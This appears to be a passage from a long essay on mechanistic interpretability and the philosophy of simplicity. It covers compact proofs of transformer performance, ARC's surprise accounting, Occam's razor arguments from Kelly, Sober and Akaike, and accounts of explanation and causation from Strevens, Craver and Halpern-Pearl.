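Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by what it helps to prove. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it performs well. A better understanding allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

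The test case was a transformer with one attention head and no MLP that takes four integers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next lower one, and copies whatever it attends to into the output.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads the weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in a run of the program. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program assumes the worst possible values, which Gross and colleagues describe as a pessimal ablation. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

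| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

Brute force runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof treats the parts of the network separately and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, from which the rest follow. It takes about four million times less computation and loses less than five percentage points. It is called cubic because the computation grows with the cube of the number of integers. The last column gives an estimate of how many free parameters are left to measure once the proof's assumptions are in place.

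In work on compact proofs, the length of a proof is measured by the time it takes to run, which Kolmogorov complexity does not count. "Try every input" takes few bits to state, but it is the longest proof because it takes the most time to run.

Some evidence suggested that the bounds reflect how well the explanation fits. Several sub-cubic proofs assume that a single pattern, the size of the number, determines attention. At the same proof length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks where this pattern was more dominant. But the bounds also depend on the proof writer's skill. Without one algebraic trick for bounding sums, the sub-cubic guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9% at about the same proof length.

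Wu and colleagues applied the method to the unresolved dispute between the two research teams whose mechanisms for the same task contradict each other. They proposed a third explanation that combines observations from both teams, and tested it on 100 networks. The resulting proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. They guaranteed nothing for about half, and inspection showed that many of these networks did not follow the explanation. Proofs from one of the older explanations guaranteed 0% accuracy every time. Wu and colleagues note that this older explanation does describe real patterns in the weights, and that a cleverer proof might have made better use of them. A failed proof is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, though a tight guarantee is strong evidence for one.

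MLPs are harder to compress than attention. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had established what the MLP does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles' areas add up to approximately the required integral. This let them bound the MLP's error in time proportional to its parameter count, without running it on every pair of numbers.

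### The trouble with noise

Small errors that nobody understands are a major obstacle to making such proofs shorter. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula that shows how they build up. If ε is the bound on the error after each layer, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le s_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

where δ is the new error that layer ℓ introduces and s is the most by which that layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If every layer can double a difference, an error that enters ten layers before the end may count a thousandfold. Actual errors usually cancel to some extent, but a proof can only use this if there is a reason for the cancellation that someone can state. Gross and colleagues met the problem even in their one-layer networks. When they simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound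 was orders of magnitude above the real error and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that often no short, readable reason exists for why such noise stays small.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* also addresses the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of latents, and the paper shows how to turn one into a proof in principle. Part of the error comes from several latents acting on the same neuron. Keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 10% of the MLP's performance with ordinary crosscoders and 60% with crosscoders trained to reduce this overlap. The bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model, a small one that writes children's stories.

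### Surprise accounting

ARC helped fund the work on compact proofs but thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that it is very hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, though mathematicians expect it. ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which treat anything unexplained as random and can be revised if someone later finds a pattern. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but without the guarantee that a proof provides.

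To compare such explanations, ARC adds up two amounts of surprise, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Its worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits, and the total falls to 107.25 bits.

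The circuit has two halves with the same layout, and its NOT gates follow a pattern across them. Stating this takes 15 more bits but makes TRUE slightly more likely, which reduces the surprise by 15.08 bits. The total therefore falls by only 0.08 bits, to 107.17. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, and stating this takes seven more bits. Together, the patterns imply that one half is the exact negation of the other, so their OR must be TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total falls to 23 bits.

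The sum has the same form as a two-part code but a different purpose. The shortest code for the 256 outputs would be something like "always TRUE", which describes the behaviour and ignores the circuit. Surprise accounting is used to explain why this particular circuit behaves that way. It can also favour a large explanation. If a network has memorised a set of facts and no other explanation has a lower total than a lookup table, ARC accepts the table as good enough.

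The bit counts still depend on a choice of vocabulary. An OR takes one bit because the accounting treats AND and OR as equally likely, and each possible place for a NOT gate is likewise given a one-half chance of having one. If that chance were three in ten, the pattern of NOT gates would take about 15.5 bits to state and save only 15.08, so it would no longer be worth stating by itself. The 23-bit explanation would still win, because its lead is far larger than any such adjustment.

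## Whether simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true or to predict well

Scoring an explanation in bits rewards brevity, but it does not establish that brief explanations tend to be true. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, compares Occam's razor to a broken thermometer. An indicator has to respond to what it indicates, but the razor selects the simple theory whether the truth is simple or complex. Simple theories are easier to test and explain more, but a complex truth would lack these properties, and Kelly calls it wishful thinking to infer that the truth has them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have made more progress in justifying elegance, the simplicity of a theory's principles, than in justifying parsimony, which is what a count of components measures.

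Researchers can read every weight and record every activation in a trained network, but they may still need Occam's razor because they cannot run every test. A network with 100 attention heads has about 10³⁰ possible circuits made of heads, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Researchers therefore choose an explanation after a limited number of tests, which many other explanations might also have passed.

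### Silence and denial

In *Ockham's Razors*, Elliott Sober distinguishes the razor of silence, which means declining to posit a cause that the evidence does not require, from the razor of denial, which means concluding that the cause does not exist. Fleig-Goldstein, in seminar notes on the book, compares the two to agnosticism and atheism.

A claim is always at least as probable as the same claim with something added, so it is easy to defend leaving a possible second cause unmentioned. For example, "the ignition lead leaks" is at least as probable as "the ignition lead leaks and the battery is weak". Zukerman calls this virtue modesty and lists it separately from simplicity. The same argument doesn't support denying the second cause, because "the ignition lead leaks and the battery is fine" also adds a claim.

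In the XOR network, the claim that {v₁} is sufficient does not specify what v₂ does. The further claim that v₂ plays no part is false, because the intact network depends on v₂.

A defender of denial can reply that researchers cannot stay silent about v₂ once they use the circuit to predict what happens when v₂ is deleted. They have to assume something about its effect, and leaving v₂ out of the calculation amounts to assuming it has none. This is a fair point, but in a network they can delete v₂ and measure the effect. Denial needs support from parsimony only for components and inputs that nobody has tested.

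### Simplicity as a goal and as a means

In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos drew another distinction, between two ways data-mining researchers use the razor. Some prefer the simpler of two models that do equally well on new data, because they consider simplicity a goal in itself. Others expect the simpler of two models with equal error on the training data to do better on new data. Domingos accepted simplicity as a goal, which he saw as a preference for models that people can understand, but he rejected the expectation of greater accuracy as false in general and unreliable in practice.

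Simplicity is a sensible goal only if simpler models are easier to understand. Even if simpler models are not more accurate in general, they may be for some tasks and some measures of simplicity. The number of parameters is a poor measure for neural networks. In the experiments in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the training data.

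If two circuits match the full model equally well on the prompts tried so far, a researcher who expects the smaller one to do better on other prompts is assuming that simplicity is a guide to accuracy. The researcher can test both circuits on new prompts without that assumption, usually with little compute.

### The Bayesian penalty on flexibility

Bayesian statistics offers a reason to prefer simple hypotheses even without assuming beforehand that they are more probable. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under the second hypothesis, the probability of k heads in ten tosses is an average over all biases θ:

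$$P(k \mid \text{unknown bias}) = \int_0^1 \binom{10}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{10-k}\,d\theta = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.091$$

The unknown-bias hypothesis gives every number of heads k in ten tosses the same probability, 1/11. A fair coin gives six heads with probability 0.205, so six heads favour the fair coin by more than two to one. It gives nine heads with probability 0.010, so nine heads favour the unknown bias by about nine to one. Any result from three to seven heads favours the fair coin, because it concentrates 89% of its probability there, compared with 45% for the unknown bias. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this concentration precision and count it as a virtue separate from simplicity.

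*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats the razor as objectively built into such comparisons, with no need for a prior that favours simple models. Kelly replies that the preference is still in the prior, in the probabilities given to the specific versions of each theory. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in ten. If each theory gets a prior of one half, each version of the complex theory gets one twentieth. When the evidence rules out all but one of those versions, the simple theory is ten times as probable as the remaining version, although both fit the evidence equally well. If all eleven possibilities had started with equal priors, the two would now be equally probable. Because the theories have different numbers of versions, the priors can't be equal both between theories and between versions.

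The coin example has the same feature. The hypothesis that the bias is exactly 0.6 gives six heads a probability of 0.251, which is higher than the fair-coin hypothesis gives. The penalty applies to hypotheses that spread their probability over many outcomes, whether or not they seem complicated.

This penalty does not consistently favour small circuits. A circuit keeps the full model's weights, so the researcher chooses only its components. Suppose the researcher gives every circuit size the same prior and divides it equally among the circuits of that size. In a model with 100 heads, there are about 75 million circuits of five heads and 10²⁹ of 50, so any particular five-head circuit starts out about 10²¹ times as probable as any particular 50-head one. But choosing 95 heads to keep is the same as choosing five to drop, so there are as many 95-head circuits as five-head ones, and this prior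 favours them just as strongly. If every circuit gets the same prior instead, size makes no difference. A strict pass-or-fail test cannot show which prior is right, because it eliminates some circuits without ranking the rest.

The argument works better for descriptions of what a component does. "This latent responds to the word *plaintiff*" is compatible with far fewer patterns of activation than "this latent responds to legal text". If the latent does respond to that word and to nothing else, the evidence supports the specific label more strongly than the vague one, although the specific label is no shorter.

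### Fewer parameters and better predictions

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved in the 1970s that, under certain conditions, one can estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source. The estimate is the model's best fit minus a charge for its adjustable parameters. Kelly writes the score for a theory T with n parameters and evidence E as

$$\text{AIC} = \log P(E \mid T[\hat\theta]) - n$$

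where θ̂ stands for the parameter values that fit best and a higher score is better. For six heads in ten tosses, the fair coin has no parameters and scores −6.93. The best-fitting bias is 0.6, which fits slightly better at −6.73 but falls to −7.73 after the charge. With nine heads, the adjustable coin wins by −4.25 to −6.93.

In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Sober used this theorem to explain why scientists are right to value simplicity. Extra parameters let a model fit accidents of the sample, so a model with fewer parameters often predicts better. Its better predictions do not make it more likely to be true. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. An estimate of the chance of heads from ten tosses will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, while the false assumption that the coin is fair is off by one. The false assumption gives better forecasts, measured by average squared error,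 until there are about 2,500 tosses to estimate from.

Kelly concludes that Akaike's theorem does not connect simplicity with truth, since someone who was handed the true theory might still predict better with an oversimplified one. He also points out that scientists want more than forecasts of new data from the same source. They can use a true causal theory to predict the effects of interventions, but a false theory that forecasts almost perfectly can be badly wrong about those effects. Interpretability researchers also need to predict what happens when they change a component or when users send unusual prompts.

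Akaike's trade-off mostly does not apply to a network whose weights are all known. Running the full model predicts its output exactly, so no simplification can predict it better. Circuits of every size also have zero adjustable parameters, so Akaike's criterion does not penalize the larger ones. Overfitting can still come from the search, because a circuit chosen as the best of millions on 50 prompts will probably look better on those prompts than on others. It can also affect explanations with numbers estimated from samples, such as a rule with a fitted threshold. In these cases a simpler explanation may predict the network better, but testing on fresh prompts measures this directly.

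### Fewest changes of mind

Kelly's own defence of the razor does not require the truth to be simple. He compares the razor to the advice of a local resident who sends every lost driver to the same motorway entrance without knowing where any of them lives. The advice is good even if the entrance lies in the wrong direction, because drivers who ignore it will have to turn round and come back.

His main example is a device that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. Nobody knows how many it will emit or when the last will come. A scientist who always answers with the number seen so far changes the answer at most once per particle. Suppose another scientist has seen two particles and guesses three. If no more arrive, this scientist must eventually go back to two or never reach the truth. A third particle may then appear and force a return to three. After that, the device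 can force as many changes on this scientist as on the first, so the early guess has added an unnecessary reversal.

The same pattern appears in statistics. In one of Kelly's examples, the task is to find which of two averages differ from zero, when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. At around 200 observations, BIC, a score similar to Akaike's that can converge on the true model, comes to favour the answer that both are zero. It switches to one nonzero average at around 30,000 observations and to two when the sample reaches millions.

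The argument assumes that the method is certain to reach the truth eventually, that any hidden complexity will eventually be detected, and that changes of mind are what should be minimized. It also concerns the worst case, so a scientist who guesses three may be lucky. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* extends the result to methods that choose partly at random. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* calls the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, though probably fixable.

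Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, raises a more basic objection. People who board an aircraft bet their lives on theories, so they need some assurance that the next prediction will be right. Knowing that a method minimises reversals in the worst case does not assure them that its current answer is right. Fitzpatrick also notes that the argument gives no reason to prefer one theory over another when both agree on all possible data.

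Some of these premises hold for circuits. If a circuit must match the full model on every input tried, each new input can only rule circuits out, so the smallest remaining circuit can only stay the same size or grow. This resembles the particle count, and it gives researchers a reason to start with small circuits. Kelly's version of the razor also requires them to wait when several answers are equally simple. In the XOR network, if every test has had x₁ = 0, then {v₁}, {v₄} and {v₅} all pass, and the razor requires the researcher to choose none of them until a test with x₁ = 1 leaves only {v₁}.

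But where the search ends depends on what the researcher is looking for. Researchers who start small in the XOR network and add nodes only when tests show that more are needed will end with one node if they want a sufficient set, and with five if they want every node that the intact network needs. As with the aircraft, this method gives no estimate of how likely the resulting circuit is to fail on the next prompt.

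### Priors that favour short programs

A bolder approach is to assume from the start that short descriptions are more probable. In the theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff began in the 1960s, a hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits gets a prior of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves the probability. The physicist Harold Jeffreys had earlier proposed a simplicity postulate for what Fleig-Goldstein calls first priors. These priors contain no empirical assumptions, so observation cannot justify them.

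One argument for a simplicity prior does not assume that the world is simple. Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one. Only finitely many hypotheses have descriptions below any given length, so the total probability of all longer ones must shrink towards zero as that length increases. This constraint applies to every prior, but it is very weak. A prior can give 300-bit hypotheses more probability than 50-bit ones, as long as the probability eventually declines with length.

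Kelly objects that program length depends on arbitrary conventions, including the choice of programming language and the way instruments encode the data. If a sensor records green as 0 and blue as 1, a run of green emeralds is a string of zeros and compresses well. If it records grue as 0 and bleen as 1, the string of zeros instead represents emeralds that change from green to blue. He doubts that such conventions could point to facts about particles or galaxies. He is also unimpressed by theorems that guarantee good predictions from short rules. They rely on there being few short rules, so an equally small set of very long rules would have the same guarantee.

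For neural networks, a prior over functions can be based on evidence instead of assumed from the start. Researchers can set a network's weights at random millions of times, or train it thousands of times, and count how often each function results. Experiments can therefore partly answer whether networks favour functions with short descriptions.

### Which functions training favours

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, ran this experiment on functions of seven binary inputs. Such a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 input patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ of them, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and recorded which function each draw produced. They estimated a function's complexity K(f) by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. The probability of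 a function fell roughly as

$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

The exact rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. A bias of 2⁻ᴷ cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. With a slightly weaker bias, such as 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ, each additional 100 bits of complexity would make a level about a thousand times as likely, and most random networks would compute complex functions.

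Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in some networks by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained networks with strong and weak bias on 64 of the 128 patterns and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training patterns perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on the test patterns. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones. When it was very complex, both did badly. The bias therefore helped only because the targets were simple. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner would have had an advantage.

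The bias toward simplicity could also be too strong. The function that strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, so even in their case the simplest function that fit the data was not reliably the true one.

On two standard image sets, handwritten digits and small photographs, a wider spread of initial weights again led to more errors on new images. The networks were too large for the full calculation, so Mingard and colleagues argue from the similarity to the earlier results. They studied classification with mostly small, fully connected networks, and expect much of the progress in large language models to come from other biases, which the training procedure introduces.

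*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, published in October 2025, lists neural networks among many systems with a simplicity bias, along with RNA, protein structures and models of financial markets. It states the bias as an upper limit on the probability of an output x, where K̃ is an estimate of complexity and a and b are constants:

$$P(x) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}$$

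Under this limit, complex outputs must be rare, but simple outputs may be rare too, so low complexity alone does not make a function a likely result.

### Simple functions with complicated implementations

These experiments concern which function a network computes, while a circuit is a claim about how the network computes it. Random weights are likely to produce a function when many settings of the weights compute it. Most of those settings have no particular structure, so a bias towards simple functions does not imply a bias towards simple mechanisms.

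For example, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) examines a perceptron, a network of a single neuron, with seven binary inputs. Its seven weights and one bias term take three bits each, so there are 2²⁴ settings, or about 16.8 million, few enough for a computer to try them all. If the neuron outputs 1 only when the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias is above zero, 717,517 settings, about 4% of the total, produce the function that is always 0. Hardly any function is simpler to state. But once we know that the network computes it, specifying which of these settings the network has still takes about 19.5 bits, compared with 24 bits for an arbitrary setting.

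The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If a fraction 2⁻ᴷ of all N-bit weight settings produces a function, then 2ᴺ⁻ᴷ settings produce it, and most of them take about N − K bits to specify even given the function. For a simple function in a large network, K is much smaller than N, so a typical implementation takes almost as many bits to describe as random weights.

Trained networks are not random samples, and training may produce some implementations more often than others. The permutation networks that Wu and colleagues studied, for instance, more often learned the building block that takes fewer neurons. But the networks that Yip and colleagues examined find the remainder of a sum by approximating an integral, even though the task can be stated in one line. A researcher who expected the mechanism to be as simple as the task would have looked for ordinary addition followed by a subtraction.

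## Which details an explanation may leave out

Suppose a researcher knew every step by which a network approximates an integral to find a remainder. The researcher would still have to decide which steps to report. At this point a preference for small explanations no longer depends on whether the truth is simple, because the researcher is choosing among known facts. It depends on which of those facts are relevant. The argument from irrelevance is as follows:

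1. An explanation should cite only what makes a difference to the outcome.
2. Parts make no difference if removing them leaves the outcome unchanged.
3. Removing everything outside the smallest sufficient set leaves the outcome unchanged.
4. So the best explanation cites only the smallest sufficient set.

Line 3 follows from the definition of a sufficient set, but it concerns removing all the parts outside the set together. A part that can be removed along with the other outside parts may still matter while they are present. In the XOR network, deleting v₂ alone changes the output, although deleting everything except v₁ does not. The argument is valid only if line 2 covers parts that are removed together, but then line 2 implies that v₂ makes no difference, which is hard to accept.

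### Removing facts and weakening them

The philosopher Michael Strevens developed a detailed procedure for finding what makes a difference to an event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the procedure starts with a description of the physical influences on the event that is full enough to entail that the event occurred. The derivation has to follow the causal process from cause to effect. Strevens then deletes every statement the entailment doesn't need and weakens the rest as far as the entailment allows, so that what remains describes only what made a difference.

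*Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) gives the example of a sultan's mother who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball that weighs exactly 2 kg. An explanation cannot leave out the ball's weight, because a 2-gram ball would have bounced off. But it can replace "exactly 2 kg" with "between 1 kg and 10 kg" and still entail that the jar broke. It mattered that the ball was fairly heavy, but its exact weight made no difference. The new explanation is better by Strevens's standard, although it mentions the same thrower, ball and jar and uses more words.

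Deleting a statement about gravity from an explanation leaves gravity's strength open, so it could have been strong enough to pull the ball down early. Ablation instead gives a component a definite value. Setting it to zero, for example, is like stating that there was no gravity. In the XOR network, we can't infer anything about the output from knowing that v₁ carries x₂ if the other nodes could have any values. We can derive the output only if we also state that the other five nodes cancel out. That statement is weaker than a list of what each node computes, but it is still about all five.

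Sometimes setting a factor to zero does not harm an explanation. *Depth*, a Montreal Review article on Strevens's 2008 book of the same name, discusses models of gases in which molecules never collide. Real molecules do collide, but collisions make no difference to whether a gas obeys Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume. A physicist can therefore assume there are no collisions and still explain the law.

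How much an explanation can leave out also depends on how precisely it describes the outcome. An explanation of why a jar broke can leave out most details, but Strevens points out that almost any physical influence becomes relevant when explaining the exact path of every shard, including the gravitational pull of a heavy bystander.

An explanation can also be weakened too far. "A rock hit the window or a sonic boom struck it" is weaker than "a rock hit the window" and could still entail that the window broke. Strevens rules out such combinations by requiring cohesion, meaning that the processes an explanation groups together must be close to one another in their fundamental physics. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the procedure selects the description that best balances generality, cohesion and accuracy, not simply the weakest one.

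It is unclear whether physics provides a principled measure of closeness. Ecologists use the same equations for lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies, although the two are physically very different. Strevens replies that such explanations are acceptable when scientists take the underlying mechanisms for granted, but shallow when the explanations stand alone. The philosopher Angela Potochnik objects that the scientists who use these equations do not seem to find the explanations shallow.

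### Neither too specific nor too general

Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks only at red things. It sees a scarlet tile and pecks. "Because the tile was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson tile. "Because the tile was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue tile. "Because the tile was red" is proportional to the effect. All three explanations cite one property of one tile, so we cannot rank them by counting parts.

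James Woodward states proportionality in terms of interventions, which are experimental changes that affect an outcome only through the factor in question. On his account, a good description of a cause tells us which changes to it would change the effect, and does not distinguish between states that would have the same effect. Woodward also holds that explanations improve as they answer more questions about what would have happened under other conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that by this standard the most detailed explanation will always be best, because it answers the most questions. One possible reply uses Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance. Once we know that the tile is red, its exact shade tells us nothing more about whether the pigeon will peck.

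Philosophers who praise abstract explanations may be praising different things. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, distinguishes four kinds of abstractness and argues that the consensus in favour of abstraction is an illusion.

To explain neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and its physical implementation. They want explanations detailed enough to run as a program, but allow them to omit the matrix arithmetic. By this standard, "the network adds two numbers and finds the remainder" is short but too general, because it states the goal without the algorithm.

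### The dispute over mechanistic detail

Philosophers who study mechanisms have often wanted explanations to contain more detail. Their standard example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. The model included channels in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecules that open and close them. Carl Craver considers it a sketch of a mechanism and not yet a fully satisfactory explanation.

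Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that an abstract description of a mechanism can explain its behaviour by showing how its parts are organised, with little detail about what the parts are. For example, suppose gene Z is activated only when substances X and Y are both present, and X also starts the production of Y. Because Y takes time to build up, a brief burst of X does not activate Z, while a long one does. This explanation leaves out the chemistry, so it applies to any substances connected in this way. It keeps all three parts and all three connections, and without Y it could not explain the delay in activating Z.

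Craver and David Kaplan replied to their critics in 2020 that adding a detail improves an explanation only if the detail is relevant. They define relevance by a contrast, such as why a nerve cell fired instead of staying silent, and hold that even a complete explanation should leave out details that make no difference to that contrast. They accept that a shorter version can be easier to use or teach, but they do not think this makes it explain more. Their view is closer to Strevens's than their critics suggested. The remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation gets worse when it omits something that does make a difference.

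The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a problem with including only relevant detail. Mechanists usually think that the motion of molecules explains a gas's behaviour better than its temperature and pressure do, but they do not require an explanation to include the exact forces between the molecules, even though those forces make some difference to the gas's behaviour. Craver and Kaplan therefore need a standard that requires the molecules but not the exact forces. Woodward's conditional irrelevance is one candidate, but it may allow an explanation to leave out the molecules as well, because temperature and pressure can make the motions of individual molecules nearly irrelevant to the gas's other large-scale properties.

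Elliott Sober argues that low-level detail never harms an explanation and that the worst it can do is explain too much. Critics answer that any one carcinogen in smoke accounts for only some of the lung cancer cases that smoking accounts for. This is a good reason not to replace "smoking" with one chemical, but a weaker objection to detail as such, because a list of all the carcinogens would cover the same cases.

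Robert Batterman and Collin Rice made a stronger case for leaving details out. Magnets and fluids are made of very different materials, but they behave similarly near certain critical temperatures. Physicists explain the similarity with a mathematical technique called renormalisation, which shows that properties such as symmetry and the number of spatial dimensions affect this behaviour, but the microscopic differences do not. A minimal model is a very simple model that behaves in the same way. Batterman and Rice argue that it explains the behaviour of real materials because renormalisation shows that the omitted details are irrelevant, not because the model shares the materials' relevant features.

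Marc Lange objected that if the model and the materials belong to the same class, they do share a relevant feature. He also argued that Batterman and Rice cannot say why the model explains the fluid and the fluid does not explain the model. One could also reply that renormalisation is an instance of Strevens's procedure, since it discards whatever makes no difference. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that magnets and fluids may be too unlike each other to meet Strevens's requirement of cohesion.

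Minimal models give little support to the argument from irrelevance, even if Batterman and Rice are right. On their account, an explanation consists of the model and a demonstration that nothing else matters, and this demonstration is not small. Such an explanation also explains what many systems have in common, while a circuit usually explains one behaviour of one network.

### Telling a part from its surroundings

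Craver's test for whether something belongs to a mechanism is mutual manipulability. A part belongs if intervening on it can change what the whole does, and intervening on what the whole does can change the part's activity. Neuroscientists test the first condition by damaging a brain region and seeing whether memory suffers, and the second by giving someone a memory task and recording activity in the region.

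Using both directions helps to exclude background conditions. A person whose heart stops can no longer read, but starting to read barely changes the heartbeat. The heart is therefore not a component of the mechanism for reading, although reading depends on it. One objection is that the activity of a whole consists of the activities of its parts, so an experimenter who gives someone a memory task may be acting on the parts directly, rather than acting on the whole and thereby affecting the parts.

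For Craver, it is enough to include a part in an explanation if changing the part changes what the whole system does, and changing what the system does also changes the part. If neither holds, that is enough to exclude it. One of a healthy person's two kidneys meets only the second condition. A donor can give one away and still have adequately filtered blood, but both kidneys work harder when there is more to filter. The answer also depends on how the job is described, because removing a kidney does reduce total filtering capacity.

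Kästner and Crook, who recommend this style of research for AI, say that functionally relevant components can be neurons, circuits or representations spread over many neurons. They also hold that relevance depends on what the investigator wants to know. For example, a surgeon who asks whether someone could donate a kidney needs an explanation that mentions both kidneys.

### Two causes when one would do

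An event is overdetermined when two causes operate at once and each is enough to produce it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the example of a forest fire in which lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. Removing either cause alone changes nothing. If each is therefore treated as irrelevant, nothing is left to explain the fire. Removing them one at a time avoids this result, because once one is gone the other has to stay, but then the order of removal determines whether the explanation cites the lightning or the match.

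J. L. Mackie defined a cause as an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition (an INUS condition). Suppose a fire follows both a lit match and a lightning strike. The match alone is not sufficient for a fire, but the match, dry wood and oxygen together are. The match is non-redundant because, without it, the wood and oxygen do not entail a fire. The sufficient condition has to be true but need not mention everything that happened, so it can leave out the lightning. The match is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning.

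Strevens thinks this misses something, because people feel that each cause takes a little away from the other. He imagines two palace attendants who throw swords at an intruder at the same moment, and both swords pierce the heart. After his procedure removes the irrelevant details, the explanation mentions one throw in terms that fit both, so it does not identify which one caused the death. This version of the shortest explanation treats both causes equally but leaves out the fact that there were two.

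Halpern and Judea Pearl use equations that state how each variable depends on others. In Halpern's modified definition, a set of variables X with values x is a cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold. Both X = x and φ actually occurred. There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of variables with actual values w, for which

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

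X is a cause of φ only if φ would not have occurred had X taken the values x′ while W kept its actual values. X must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other conditions. Without minimality, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire whenever dropping the cigarette did.

Halpern and Pearl's two earlier versions also let W take values that it did not actually have, subject to further checks. This changes the result for the forest fire:

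| Fire | Smallest sufficient sets | Causes, earlier versions | Causes, modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | {lightning, match} | lightning; match | lightning; match |
| Needs either | {lightning} and {match} | lightning; match | lightning and match jointly |

When either event would have been enough to start the fire, the modified version treats each as part of a cause. Its minimality condition applies to what has to change to prevent the fire, while the argument from irrelevance minimises what has to be present to produce it. In this case, one event is enough to produce the fire, but both must be absent to prevent it. When the fire needs both events, removing either one prevents it. An appeal to minimality therefore does not by itself justify leaving out a duplicate.

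A duplicate can also get partial credit. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

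An explanation can also say that "lightning or a match" caused the fire, without singling out either one. Halpern and Pearl reject such causes because a more specific cause can always be given once all the facts are known. In *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, Günther agrees with the philosopher Carolina Sartorio that such causes exist, and extends Halpern and Pearl's framework to include them.

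### Spares that never act

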